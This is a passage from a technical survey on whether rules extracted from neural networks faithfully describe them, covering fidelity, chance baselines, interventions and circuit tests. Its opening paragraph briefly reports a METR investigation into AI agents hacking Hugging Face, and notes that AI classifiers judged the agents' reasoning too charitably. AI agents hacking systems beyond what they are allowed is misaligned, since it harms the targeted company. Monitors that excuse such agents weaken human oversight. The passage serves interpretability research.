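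A model's judgements can also have a consistent slant, which rules learned from them would copy. Kumar and colleagues mention an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, into a 2026 incident in which AI agents hacked the company Hugging Face. METR's researchers classified the agents' messages with simple text patterns, which they designed with the help of AI. The report noted that AI systems tended to describe the agents' reasoning too charitably. Rules learned from those systems' verdicts on the messages would have reflected this bias instead of the agents' behaviour.

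Another way to get a rule from a language model is to ask for it. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, gave GPT-4 small sets of objects, such as "medium blue rectangle", and told it which were "wudsy", a made-up word. After each set, GPT-4 had to state the rule it had inferred and then label the next set. Loo and colleagues converted the stated rules into Python, checked the conversions by hand, and compared the labels the rules produced with GPT-4's own.

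Thirty-four of the rules were built from "and", "or" and "not", including "either but not both". GPT-4's labels matched its stated rule for 96.3% of the objects, but its final rule was equivalent to the true one in only 15 of the 34 cases (44.1%). Another 78 rules compared objects within a set, as in "the only blue object". On a sample of these, the labels matched the stated rule 95.5% of the time, but none of the final rules was right. GPT-4's stated rules therefore closely matched how it labelled objects but were often wrong about the rule that produced the data.

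One of the failures involves an exception to an exception. The true rule was that every object is wudsy except circles, unless the circle is blue. As a program:

```
wudsy(X) :- object(X), not ab1(X).
ab1(X)   :- circle(X), not blue(X).
```

GPT-4's final answer, "rectangle or triangle", left out the blue circles but fit 93% of the labels it had seen. Another run used a different list of objects and the same rule in a different logical form, and GPT-4 gave a correct equivalent of the rule.

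The 96.3% is also weaker evidence about the model than it seems. Loo and colleagues warn that nothing guarantees a connection between a language model's explanation and the process behind its answers, so they compare the two. But the instructions told GPT-4 to explain the rule before giving the labels, so it could simply apply the rule it had just written. The result doesn't show what GPT-4 does when nobody asks for a rule, and its accuracy did differ in that case. On the last quarter of the objects, it was right 98.7% of the time without stating a rule and 93.4% when it had to state one. Researchers can also look for rules inside a language model's components, which don't depend on the model's own explanations.

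## How closely the rules agree with the network's predictions

Papers on rule extraction usually use one number, fidelity, to support the claim that their rules describe the network. Fidelity is the share of examples on which the rules and the network make the same prediction. It should be read alongside the accuracy of both, because the two accuracies set a minimum and a maximum for how often the predictions can agree.

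### The range that accuracy allows

The gap between the network's accuracy and the rules' accuracy limits how often they can agree, as it did for NeSyViT and the standard transformer. With accuracies of 70% for the network and 44% for the rules, the network gets at least 26 of every 100 images right that the rules get wrong, so the two can agree on at most 74.

For the lower limit, suppose that their mistakes never fall on the same image. With accuracies of 97% and 98%, the network is wrong on 3 images in 100 and the rules on 2. That leaves 95 on which both are right and therefore agree. In general:

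```
max(0, a + b − 1)  ≤  fidelity  ≤  1 − |a − b|
```

*The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026), which compares language models before and after compression, proves the same lower limit for the share of inputs that both models get right. Unlike that share, fidelity can exceed the smaller of the two accuracies, because it also counts inputs that both systems assign to the same wrong class.

A value inside the range still needs a baseline. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, calculate how often two independent systems would agree by chance on questions with k possible answers. Both are right on a·b of the questions and both are wrong on (1 − a)(1 − b). If they spread their mistakes evenly over the k − 1 wrong answers, they choose the same wrong answer in one of every k − 1 of these cases:

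```
chance = a·b + (1 − a)·(1 − b) / (k − 1)
```

With ten scenes and accuracies of 70% and 44%, this gives 0.308 + 0.019, or about 33%. The table applies both formulas to results from Padalkar and colleagues' 2025 paper on class-specific filters. All figures are percentages.

| Task and training | Network accuracy | Rule accuracy | Lowest possible fidelity | Chance | Reported fidelity | Highest possible fidelity |
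|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 indoor scenes, random filters | 97 | 98 | 95 | 95 | 98 | 99 |
| 5 indoor scenes, random filters | 85 | 75 | 60 | 65 | 75 | 90 |
| 10 indoor scenes, Elite BackProp | 70 | 44 | 14 | 33 | 49 | 74 |
| 43 traffic signs, random filters | 98 | 95 | 93 | 93 | 95 | 97 |
| 43 traffic signs, Elite BackProp | 98 | 85 | 83 | 83 | 85 | 87 |

The 98% fidelity in the first row is weak evidence of a connection between the rules and the network, because two unrelated classifiers with these accuracies would reach 95%. In the last row, the accuracies required fidelity to lie between 83% and 87%, so the reported 85% adds little information beyond the rules' accuracy. The 49% for ten scenes is better evidence of a connection because it is 16 points above chance, but rules that contradict the network on about half of the images still describe it poorly. The accuracies also explain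 part of the very low fidelity for networks trained with only the sparsity loss. They averaged 26% for the network and 79% for the rules, so fidelity could not have exceeded 47%.

The chance formula probably sets the baseline too low, because independently built classifiers tend to make some of the same mistakes. For example, an office looks more like a home office than a bathroom, and dark photographs are hard for any classifier. Goel and colleagues found that language models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. A stricter baseline would be a second network trained separately on the same images. If it agreed with the first network as often as the rules did, the rules' fidelity would show little about the first network in particular.

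Cohen's kappa puts the figures on a common scale by dividing the agreement above chance by the most that is possible above chance:

```
kappa = (fidelity − chance) / (1 − chance)
```

Kappa is about 0.59 for the two scenes, 0.24 for the ten scenes and 0.10 for the traffic signs with Elite BackProp. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that if two classifiers give each answer equally often, and one either copies the other's answer or answers independently, kappa is the probability that it copies. They also warn that kappa can't be high when the accuracies are far apart. For the ten scenes, it could have been at most 0.61.

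### Agreement on the network's mistakes

Rules that explain a network should repeat its mistakes. Someone auditing the network cares most about the images it misclassifies, but if the network is accurate, these images have little effect on the rules' average agreement with it.

With two classes, the published figures are enough to estimate how many of the network's mistakes the rules repeat. For the two indoor scenes, the network is wrong on 3% of images, the rules are wrong on 2%, and they disagree on 2%. Whenever they disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. Subtracting the disagreements from the combined 5% of errors leaves 3%, which counts twice each image that both get wrong, so both are wrong on 1.5% of images. The rules therefore repeat about half of the network's mistakes. Rules whose mistakes were independent of the network's would repeat only 2% of them, so the 98% agreement does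 contain useful information, though the reader has to calculate it. The estimate of one half is rough because the published percentages are rounded, and the true share could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%.

With more than two classes, the network and the rules can both be wrong but with different answers, so the three figures give only a range for the share of the network's mistakes that the rules repeat. For the ten scenes, that range is 17% to 58%. The paper doesn't report the number of repeated mistakes, which would give the exact share.

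Researchers who compare image classifiers with people have developed measures of agreement. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) introduced error consistency, which applies kappa to whether two observers are right or wrong on the same images. If one observer calls a bedroom a kitchen and the other calls it an office, this counts as agreement because both are wrong. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) describes a measure that avoids this weakness. It measures how often two observers choose the same wrong class on the images that both get wrong, corrected for chance.

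Goel and colleagues cite an argument that models with similar internal mechanisms make similar mistakes. If so, shared mistakes are better evidence about a network's workings than shared correct answers. The evidence isn't conclusive, because some images are hard for everyone.

### Classes, exceptions and unfamiliar images

Average fidelity can also be high when the rules do badly on a rare class. Suppose a network labels 950 photographs as speed limits and 50 as stop signs. Rules that always answer "speed limit" have 95% fidelity but never match the network on the photographs it labels as stop signs. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists measuring fidelity separately for each class as a remedy for unbalanced data. For a single rule, it lists precision, which here means the percentage of images covered by the rule that the network assigns to the rule's class.

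Exceptions have the same problem, because by design they apply to few images. Take the small program from the section on rule learning, with every other image counted as a bathroom:

```
target(X,'bedroom') :- 54(X), not ab1(X).
ab1(X) :- 3(X).
```

Suppose that 1,000 test images give these results:

| Images | Filter 54 | Filter 3 | Network agrees with the rules | Network agrees after the exception is deleted |
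|---|---|---|---|---|
| 480 | active | inactive | 470 | 470 |
| 14 | active | active | 12 | 2 |
| 506 | inactive | either | 488 | 488 |
| 1,000 in total | | | 970 | 960 |

Deleting the only exception lowers fidelity from 97% to 96% and shrinks the rule set from three conditions to one, so anyone who trims rules as long as fidelity stays above 95% would delete it. But on the 14 images where the exception applies, the shorter rule set matches the network's prediction on only 2, down from 12 with the exception included.

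Published exceptions can affect agreement even less. With `tail` set to 0.005, an exception can cover as little as 0.5% of the training images. If it covers a similar share of the test images, deleting it lowers agreement by at most about half a percentage point.

Fidelity measured on a small group of images is also uncertain. If the rules match the network on 12 of 14 images, the 95% confidence interval for their agreement on such images runs from about 57% to 98%. For an overall fidelity of 98% on 2,000 images, the interval extends less than one percentage point either way. A paper that reports fidelity on exceptions therefore needs to report the number of images, and researchers may need to collect more images on which exceptions apply.

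Test images usually come from the same collection as the training images, so fidelity on them may not carry over to other images. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a small network to predict California house prices and fitted a linear formula to imitate it, using only the middle 80% of homes by income. He measured fidelity as R², the share of the variation in the network's predictions that the formula reproduces. R² was about 0.65 on similar homes but 0.29 on the lowest-income tenth. It was again about 0.65 on the highest-income tenth, although the network's error had nearly doubled there. Steady fidelity on unfamiliar inputs therefore doesn't mean that either the network or its imitation is still reliable there.

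### Choosing rules for their fidelity

NeSyFOLD's learner learns from the correct labels, so it doesn't optimize fidelity directly. *Explaining CNN Classifications Using Small Patches* (Boutay, Leblanc and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that does. Its rules use pixel values and the probability that a small patch of the image belongs to a certain class. For each training image, the algorithm builds a rule by repeatedly adding the condition that raises fidelity most. It then keeps the rules that cover the most images until every training image is covered by at least one.

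Every rule must match the network on all the training images it covers, so fidelity on the training set is 100% by construction. On test images, fidelity is 99% for handwritten digits and 91% for facial expressions, but 77% for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The CIFAR-10 rule set has 22,233 rules for 50,000 training images, and each rule covers only six images on average, so the rule set comes close to storing the network's answers image by image.

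The 77% figure also overstates the agreement, because Boutay and colleagues count the rules as agreeing with the network on the 24% of test images where no rule applies. On the other images, the rules match the network about 69% of the time.

They do report a figure that most papers leave out, the network's accuracy on the images where it agrees with the rules, which is 93.95%. With it, the share of repeated mistakes can be calculated exactly:

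```
repeated mistakes = fidelity · (1 − accuracy where they agree)
                    / (1 − network accuracy)
                  = 0.7655 · 0.0605 / 0.0735
                  ≈ 0.63
```

The rules match the network on 63% of its mistakes and 78% of its correct answers. Leaving out the images without a rule lowers these shares to about 46% and 71%.

*Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) helps to explain the gap between training and test images. It distinguishes fidelity on a given set of examples from the probability of agreement on a new input drawn from a given distribution, and derives how many examples an extractor needs to guarantee the second. In the simplest textbook version of such a guarantee, a program chooses from N possible trees one that matches the network on all m examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the tree's fidelity on new inputs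 is then at least 1 − ε, provided that

```
m ≥ ln(N/δ) / ε
```

If there are a million possible trees, 1,682 examples are enough for 95% confidence that fidelity is at least 99%. There are so many possible rule sets with 22,233 rules that even 50,000 examples give no guarantee of fidelity. A short rule set is easier to read, and its fidelity is also more likely to hold on new images if they resemble the old ones.

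*Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (2025) scores a decision tree on both its estimated agreement with the black box and an explainability measure that favours small trees and features the user prefers. Using both scores shows the trade-off between agreement and explainability, which a single fidelity figure does not show.

### Different rules with equal fidelity

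Two rule sets with the same fidelity can still contradict each other. If each disagrees with the network on 5% of images, with no overlap, they disagree with each other on 10%. Two rule sets for the ten scenes, each with a fidelity of 49%, could disagree on every image. Rule sets can also give the same answers for different reasons, as the bathtub and tile rules did.

Machine-learning researchers call the existence of many equally good models the Rashomon effect. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) defines the Rashomon set as all models whose loss is within a chosen tolerance of the lowest loss found. This causes two problems for rule extraction, because one network can have many rule sets with nearly equal fidelity, and one data set can produce many networks with nearly equal accuracy. Even a perfect account of one network therefore describes what *Scaling Inherently Interpretable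 Language Models* (2026) calls "one arbitrary member of the Rashomon set".

The second problem matters to anyone who reads the rules as knowledge about bedrooms or diseases, but not to a company that only wants to know how its deployed network works. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* proposes fixing the list of concepts before training, so that explanations from different runs at least share a vocabulary. More data may also help. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which explanations from equally good models became more consistent as the training set grew.

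There is little evidence on how stable extracted rules are. Padalkar and colleagues ran NeSyFOLD five times per task and reported the spread. For 43 traffic signs with Elite BackProp, fidelity was 0.85 ± 0.13 and rule-set size was 99 ± 28. Four runs with fidelity near 0.91 and one near 0.6 would give about the same mean and spread, so the average may not be close to any single run. On the other tasks, the spread in fidelity was at most 0.03. Rule-set size varied more, for example 12 ± 5 for two scenes with Elite BackProp.

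Two runs can both reach a fidelity of 0.93 with twelve conditions each and have no condition in common, so stable fidelity doesn't imply stable rules. The spread in fidelity across runs also doesn't show how much of the variation comes from the network and how much from the learner. The 2025 paper gives averages over five runs without any spread. Boutay and colleagues ran their method only once because it takes so long to compute, but they expect little variation based on their past experiments.

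### Testing fidelity as a metric

Eshbaugh argues that people too easily assume a simple model with high fidelity has captured what makes the network good. In another experiment, he fitted a linear formula to a network that predicted medical insurance costs. The formula had a fidelity of 0.92, but its R² on the true costs was 0.67, compared with 0.87 for the network and 0.78 for a linear formula fitted directly to the data.

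The criticism applies only to people who use rules to learn about the task. For those who want to understand the network, Zhou's answer that accuracy is irrelevant still applies. The insurance result may also be unusual. If a network fails to explain 0.13 of the variation in the true values, its best linear imitation can score at most 0.13 below the best linear formula for the data. The gap here was 0.11, so a simple linear correction would have removed most of the network's errors, which suggests that the network was poorly fitted.

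In a larger study, *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues at Meta (2026) examined when researchers can study an open language model to learn about a closed one. They gave eleven models yes-or-no questions about short passages and recorded how strongly each model favoured one answer over the other. They measured prediction fidelity as the squared correlation between two models' preferences. For a Llama model and GPT-4o, it was 0.66 over all questions but only 0.42 and 0.35 when they split the questions by correct answer. Much of the agreement came from both models telling "yes" questions from "no" questions. Rules for bathrooms and bedrooms can score well in the same way, and measuring fidelity within a single true class would reveal this.

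Chlenski and colleagues then deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and compared how much each deletion changed the models' preferences. The median agreement between pairs of models was 0.45, compared with 0.72 for their predictions. Models that gave the same answers often relied on different sentences. The gap narrowed when the researchers separated the questions by correct answer and reversed for questions both models got right, so part of it came from pooling the questions. The result is still a good reason not to assume that models giving the same answers rely on the same parts of the prompt.

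*A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) distinguishes external fidelity, which is agreement on predictions, from internal fidelity, which is agreement between the decision processes. All the figures in this section except those from the deleted sentences measure external fidelity. Testing internal fidelity requires interventions on the network.

### A minimum report

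Even external fidelity is often reported poorly. Alsowail and colleagues define fidelity and list it among their measures, but they give no value for it. On the breast cancer data, they removed three rules to raise accuracy, and the remaining eleven reached 92%. A set of four rules had the same accuracy. They chose these four by Shapley values, which estimate how much each rule contributes to the predictions. Without fidelity values, a reader can't tell which set agrees more closely with the network's predictions.

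A paper that presents extracted rules as a description of a network should report at least:

- which network the rules are compared with, and whether it was retrained for the extraction
- the accuracy of the network and of the rules, and the fidelity that chance would give at those accuracies
- a table that counts, for each class the network chose, which classes the rules chose
- the number of mistakes the network made and the number that the rules repeated with the same wrong class
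- the number of images on which an exception changed the outcome, with fidelity on those images before and after deleting the exceptions
- the share of images that no rule covers, and how the fidelity figure treats them
- fidelity on at least one set of images that differs from the training data
- the spread over several runs, first with the same network and then with retrained ones, and how often the rules from different runs agree with each other

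Readers could calculate most of these figures without new experiments if researchers published, for every test image, the network's class, the rules' class, the correct class and the rule that applied. Goel and colleagues similarly ask language model developers to release predictions for individual questions alongside benchmark scores.

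## Whether the rules describe how the network decides

Even a sound and complete rule set, which agrees with a network on every input, can misdescribe how the network reaches its answers, because two systems can give the same outputs and work differently. For example, one program might sum the whole numbers from 1 to n by adding them one at a time, while another multiplies n by n + 1 and halves the result. They give the same answer for every n. But altering the first program's running total halfway through changes its answer, while the second program has no running total to alter.

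In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion piece on language-processing systems, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urge researchers to state which quality of an explanation they are evaluating, and to keep faithfulness separate from plausibility. They also argue that a yes-or-no standard of faithfulness may be unrealistic and that a graded one would be more useful. A graded standard suits extracted rules, because rules about active and inactive filters can't fully match a network that computes with continuous activations. It makes more sense to test which of the rules' claims hold, and on what share of images.

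### Explaining a network or replacing it

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should design models that are interpretable from the start instead of explaining black boxes afterward. She says that explaining black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practices and could cause catastrophic harm. Her argument creates a dilemma for rule extraction. If the rules always agree with the network, they can make the decisions and the network's final layers are unnecessary. If they sometimes disagree, the explanation is wrong in those cases, and a user who has only the rules can't tell which cases they are.

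One reply is that the network may already be in use. A regulator investigating its past decisions needs to know how it made them, and a better model built afterwards can't show that. Another reply is that an imperfect description can still be useful. If tests show that a rule correctly predicts, for 95% of images, what happens when a filter goes silent, an engineer learns something from it.

Replacing a network is also harder than the dilemma suggests. Rudin counts computer vision among the fields where interpretable models could replace black boxes, but a NeSyFOLD-style hybrid still relies on a neural network to turn pixels into predicates. Her argument is strongest where the hybrid loses almost no accuracy, as on the tasks with two or three scenes. In those cases there is little reason to let the final layers decide and use the rules only to explain them. Replacing the final layers is harder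 to justify on the ten indoor scenes, where NeSyFOLD's rules were 28 points less accurate than the ordinary network.

### What a default rule predicts

A rule about filters makes claims about what would happen if someone changed those filters. Take a small program in which an exception has an exception of its own, and every image that is not a bedroom counts as a bathroom:

```
target(X,'bedroom') :- 54(X), not ab1(X).
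ab1(X) :- 3(X), not ab2(X).
ab2(X) :- 7(X).
```

An experimenter can run the network on an image, switch one filter on or off by hand, and let the remaining layers finish the computation. The program predicts these results:

| Active filters | Change | Class before | Class after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | Switch off 54 | bedroom | bathroom |
| 54 | Switch on 3 | bedroom | bathroom |
| 54 | Switch on 7 | bedroom | bedroom |
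| 54 and 3 | Switch off 3 | bathroom | bedroom |
| 54 and 3 | Switch on 7 | bathroom | bedroom |
| 54, 3 and 7 | Switch off 7 | bedroom | bathroom |
| None | Switch on 7 | bathroom | bathroom |

The hybrid model obeys all seven predictions by construction, because the program chooses its class. The original network may not. Suppose its final layer outputs "bedroom" when this score is above zero, with 1 for an active filter and 0 for an inactive one:

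```
score = 4·f54 − 6·f3 + 5·f7 − 2
```

This network passes the first six tests. In the last test, switching on filter 7 raises the score from −2 to 3, so the network outputs "bedroom" while the program still outputs "bathroom". Filter 7 is direct evidence for a bedroom in the network, but in the program it only cancels an exception. If no test photograph activates filter 7 without filter 54, the program's fidelity can be 100%, and only the intervention reveals the difference.

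The two rows in which the class should stay the same therefore matter as much as the others. A program with nested exceptions implies that filter 7 makes no difference unless filter 3 is active, and testing only the rows where the class should change would not check this.

### Carrying out the test

Sawant and Krejčí describe reverse engineering as a cycle in which researchers break a network into components, guess what each one does, and test the guess, for example by changing activations while the network runs. Extracted rules would serve as the guesses. Researchers can switch off a filter by setting its feature map to zero, but the later layers may never have received an all-zero map from that filter during training. It is more natural to substitute a map from an image on which the filter was inactive.

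Switching on a filter is harder, because the experimenter has to choose a pattern and a strength, and the rule requires only that the map's norm be above the threshold. Copying the filter's map from another image on which it was active is probably the fairest choice. A change right at the threshold would be an unfair test of the rules. For example, raising filter 54's norm from 4.6 to 4.7, just past its threshold of 4.66, can change the hybrid model's class but will hardly affect the original network.

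It is also better to score the cases where the rules predict a change separately, because rules that name the wrong filters can still have high overall accuracy. Suppose the rules use 20 of the 512 filters and the experimenter switches off each filter in turn. The rules predict no change for the other 492. Most single filters probably have little effect on the network's class, so rules that name the wrong 20 could still be right about 96% of the time. If the rules predict a change in 200 cases and the network's class changes in 60 of them, those predictions are right 30% of the time. If switching off similarly active filters that the rules don't mention changes the class in 50 of 200 cases, the rules identify the important filters hardly better than chance.

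The predicted class can also stay the same when a filter is silenced because other filters carry the same information. Silencing filter 54 might lower the bedroom score from 9 to 5 while the bathroom score stays at 3. The rule is then only partly right, because filter 54 counts towards "bedroom" but the network can choose that class without it. Recording the scores as well as the class gives the kind of graded result that Jacovi and Goldberg recommend.

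These changes don't test whether the network contains anything like `ab1`, because a program without abnormality predicates can make the same seven predictions. To test for `ab1`, the experimenter would have to find a unit in the final layers that is active when filter 3 is active and filter 7 is not. Switching on that unit for an image of an ordinary bedroom, with filter 3 still inactive, should then block the class. The invented network above has no such unit, because a single weighted sum determines the class.

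### Testing predicates by blurring the picture

*Learning Interpretable Logic Rules from Deep Vision Models* (Geng, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents VisionLogic, a successor to NeuroLogic that uses interventions to find which part of an image makes a predicate true. Each predicate is a unit that feeds the network's last layer, together with a threshold. When a predicate is true, a heatmap suggests which regions of the image affect the unit. VisionLogic blurs the most promising region and reruns the network, enlarging the blurred region until the predicate becomes false.

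A later version of the work tested this on 100 ImageNet validation images for each of two networks. Blurring switched off 274 of 276 predicates in a vision transformer and 116 of 129 in ResNet-50. In the control, blurring randomly placed rectangles of about the same area, with the same number of attempts, switched off 105 of the 129 predicates in ResNet-50.

The control considerably weakens the result for ResNet-50. The successful regions covered a median of 46% of the picture, compared with 61% for the random regions. Blurring half of a photograph switches off most predicates wherever the blur falls, so a successful blur is only modest evidence that the predicate depends on the object in that region. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that blurring produces unusual images and that a unit may respond oddly to them.

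The blurring test connects regions to predicates, but it does not require the network's predicted class to change. VisionLogic connects predicates to classes in a separate calculation. It starts from the last layer's constant for each class, then adds the units' contributions one at a time, beginning with the unit that most favours the predicted class, and stops when that class has the highest score. The median number of units needed was one for ResNet-50 and three for the vision transformer.

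This shows that the selected units are sufficient, but a default rule also predicts that the class will disappear without them. Suppose that three units contribute to two classes, and the constants are zero:

| Unit | Fox | Dog |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 0 |

Unit A alone gives 5 to 1 for "fox", so VisionLogic stops there. Without unit A the score is 5 to 4, and the network still outputs "fox". The rule "fox if A" would fail the simplest test in the earlier table, although unit A alone is enough to produce "fox". VisionLogic's rules, as the first version describes them, also have no exceptions. They join the active predicates with "and" and "or" and leave out the inactive ones.

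Geng and colleagues also tested whether the highlighted regions help people understand a network. The 465 participants whose results they kept studied examples of a network's answers and then predicted its answers to new images. When the task was to detect a bias in telling huskies from wolves, accuracy was 25% higher with VisionLogic's regions than without an explanation. It was 10% higher for otters and beavers, a gain that was not statistically significant, and 2% lower for two kinds of fox. Having people predict a network's answers is a stricter test than asking whether they find an explanation convincing. But the participants saw regions instead of rules, and a person can predict answers correctly for the wrong reasons.

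### Replacement models for vision transformers

Other researchers test a simplified copy of a network's internal computation instead of rules. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) uses sparse autoencoders to describe every layer of a transformer as a set of features, then selects the features that matter for an image and the links between them. The selected features form a circuit. The paper scores a circuit by how much of the class score it preserves when every feature outside it has its median value:

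```
score kept = (with circuit only − with no features)
             / (with all features − with no features)
```

If the class score is 2 with every feature at its median, 12 in the full model and 11 with only the circuit, the result is 9/10. The paper calls this measure faithfulness, but it concerns the output alone. It also points out that such a measure can't ensure that the circuit reflects the network's internal computation. It therefore adds a test of the links, which removes the circuit's features in one layer and measures how much the activations of its features in later layers fall. These are the averages for 1,500 images and circuits of various sizes:

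| Test | Circuit | ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class score kept by the circuit alone | Selected | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |
| Class score kept by the circuit alone | Random | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Class score lost without the circuit | Selected | 99.6% | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Class score lost without the circuit | Random | 78.1% | 90.1% | 84.4% |
| Fall in later features | Selected | 54.5% | 54.8% | 53.8% |
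| Fall in later features | Random | 35.6% | 33.9% | 31.1% |

The three columns show vision transformers that were trained differently. The selected circuits preserve most of the output, far more than random ones do. Removing a circuit is a much less informative test, because removing random features also destroys most of the score. The links between features have moderate support, since later features lose about 54% of their activation when the selected earlier features are removed, compared with about a third when random ones are removed. A circuit can therefore reproduce nearly the whole output while much of its internal activity depends on features it leaves out.

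Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, read the links between features from the weights of a second network, which they train to imitate part of a transformer's computation. They then set the ten concepts with the strongest links for a class to their average activation and measured the transformer's accuracy on 50 ImageNet classes:

| Model | Unchanged | Ten random concepts averaged | Ten strongest concepts averaged |
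|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 60% | 66% | 22% |
| DINO | 76% | 73% | 62% |
| Supervised transformer | 70% | 66% | 44% |

Removing the strongest concepts lowers accuracy far more than removing random ones, which is good evidence that the transformers use the strongest concepts. Removing random concepts raised CLIP's accuracy by six points, so differences of that size are probably noise. The 14-point drop for DINO is weaker evidence than the 38-point drop for CLIP.

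Both methods are poorly suited to finding exceptions, because an exception that doesn't apply affects the class through its absence. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* multiplies a feature's estimated effect by the difference between its activation on the image and its median activation. If a rare feature is inactive on the image, its activation and its median are both zero, so its importance is zero and the circuit omits it, even if activating it would block the class.

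Chen and colleagues multiply the strength of each link by how often the two concepts are active together. If one concept completely blocks another, the two are never active together, so their link gets a weight of zero. The multiplication improved the results on ordinary concepts, and ablating by the raw weights alone did less damage. But the multiplication removes exactly the links that an "unless" clause would describe.

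### Correcting a network through its rules

People can also use extracted rules to decide what to change in a network. In an extension of NeSyFOLD, a person reads the rules and marks some of their concepts as desired or undesired. A doctor, for example, might notice that the rules for "malignant" depend on something irrelevant to the disease. Retraining then pushes the filters to learn the desired concepts and unlearn the undesired ones. New rules are extracted from the retrained network to check the correction.

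This check can miss features that the network still uses. Suppose a network recognises desert roads partly by the sky, and the new rules contain no filter called "sky". The network may have stopped using the sky, but the naming algorithm may also have given a sky filter another name, or the rule learner may have chosen another column that fitted the labels equally well. A more direct test is to replace the sky in the photographs and count how often the network's predicted class changes, before and after the correction.

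The same experiment could provide evidence about the original rules. If the network relies on the sky, according to the rules, then retraining it not to rely on the sky should change its answers on roads under unusual skies. Retraining it not to rely on a concept absent from the rules should change those answers less. Without that comparison, a successful correction may only show that the added training helped.

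Chen and colleagues intervene on a circuit's concepts while the network classifies an image, without using rules. This steers the network away from misleading cues. On Waterbird, a dataset where the background is a misleading cue for the kind of bird, they report an 11.0% improvement over existing methods. Because the intervention changes the concepts the network is using at that moment, the result is more direct evidence about the mechanism than new rules extracted after retraining.

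### Exceptions inside a language model

The tests on VisionLogic's predicates and on the circuits all remove something and check for a loss. None of them switches on a condition that a rule lists as an exception to see whether it blocks the class. The exceptions NeSyFOLD has extracted appear never to have been tested this way, so there is no direct evidence that any of them describes how the original network decides.

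The closest work is on a language model. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) studied the attention heads of GPT-2 small, an early and fairly small model. Attention heads are components that let the model use earlier words when it processes the current one. Each head divides its attention among the words in shares that add up to 1. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the heads' outputs and tried to explain when each resulting feature is active.

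Many features follow a simple pattern, in which one word appears and another follows somewhere later. One is active at "com" when "://" came earlier, as at the end of a web address. But the word "twitter" suppresses it. As a default rule:

```
active(X) :- earlier(X,'://'), current(X,'com'), not ab1(X).
ab1(X)    :- earlier(X,'twitter').
```

Friedman and colleagues call the second part an absence rule. It arises because attention is divided among the words in proportion to their strength. In an invented example, "://" has a strength of 4 and all other words together have a strength of 1, so "://" gets 4/5 of the attention. If its effect on the feature is +2 and the other words have none, the activation is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. Adding "twitter", with a strength of 5 and an effect of −1, raises the total strength to 10 and lowers the activation to 0.4 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.3. With a second "twitter",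 the sum is about −0.13, which counts as inactive.

The exception therefore works by degrees, whereas negation as failure either blocks a conclusion or doesn't. Adding a second "://" to the last example brings the activation back to about 0.32. A rule with a plain "unless" describes such a head only approximately. Friedman and colleagues found a few features that depend on how often a word occurs, and they classify these separately as counting rules.

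To find absence rules, they took each feature's strongest pair of words and searched for a distractor, a word that attracts more attention than the earlier word in the pair and lowers the feature's activation. They give different figures for how common distractors are. The abstract says over a fourth of the features in the first layer have them, the introduction says over a third of those that follow a word-pair pattern do, and the results section says a majority do. Between 5% and 25% of the texts that contain a feature's pair of words also contain its distractor, and the feature's activation is lower on average in those texts.

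They then tested the distractors by intervention. For first-layer features, they took texts containing the pair of words and added one to four copies of the distractor at the front. The average activation fell as they added more copies. Extracted exceptions need this kind of experiment, in which researchers identify an exception from the weights and then add it to texts where it was absent.

The result concerns the activation of a feature in one layer, and doesn't show whether the distractor changes the model's next word. Any added word also takes some attention from the others and shifts their positions, so a comparison with neutral words would show how much of the fall is due to the distractor.

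Friedman and colleagues point out that absence rules are hard to find by reading the examples that activate a feature. The texts with the highest activations lack the distractor, so someone naming the feature from them would probably call it "web addresses" and never think of Twitter. NeSyFOLD's naming algorithm also uses only the images with the strongest responses, so it can miss whatever suppresses a filter. An exception located in the layers before the filter would then appear in neither the filter's name nor the extracted rules.
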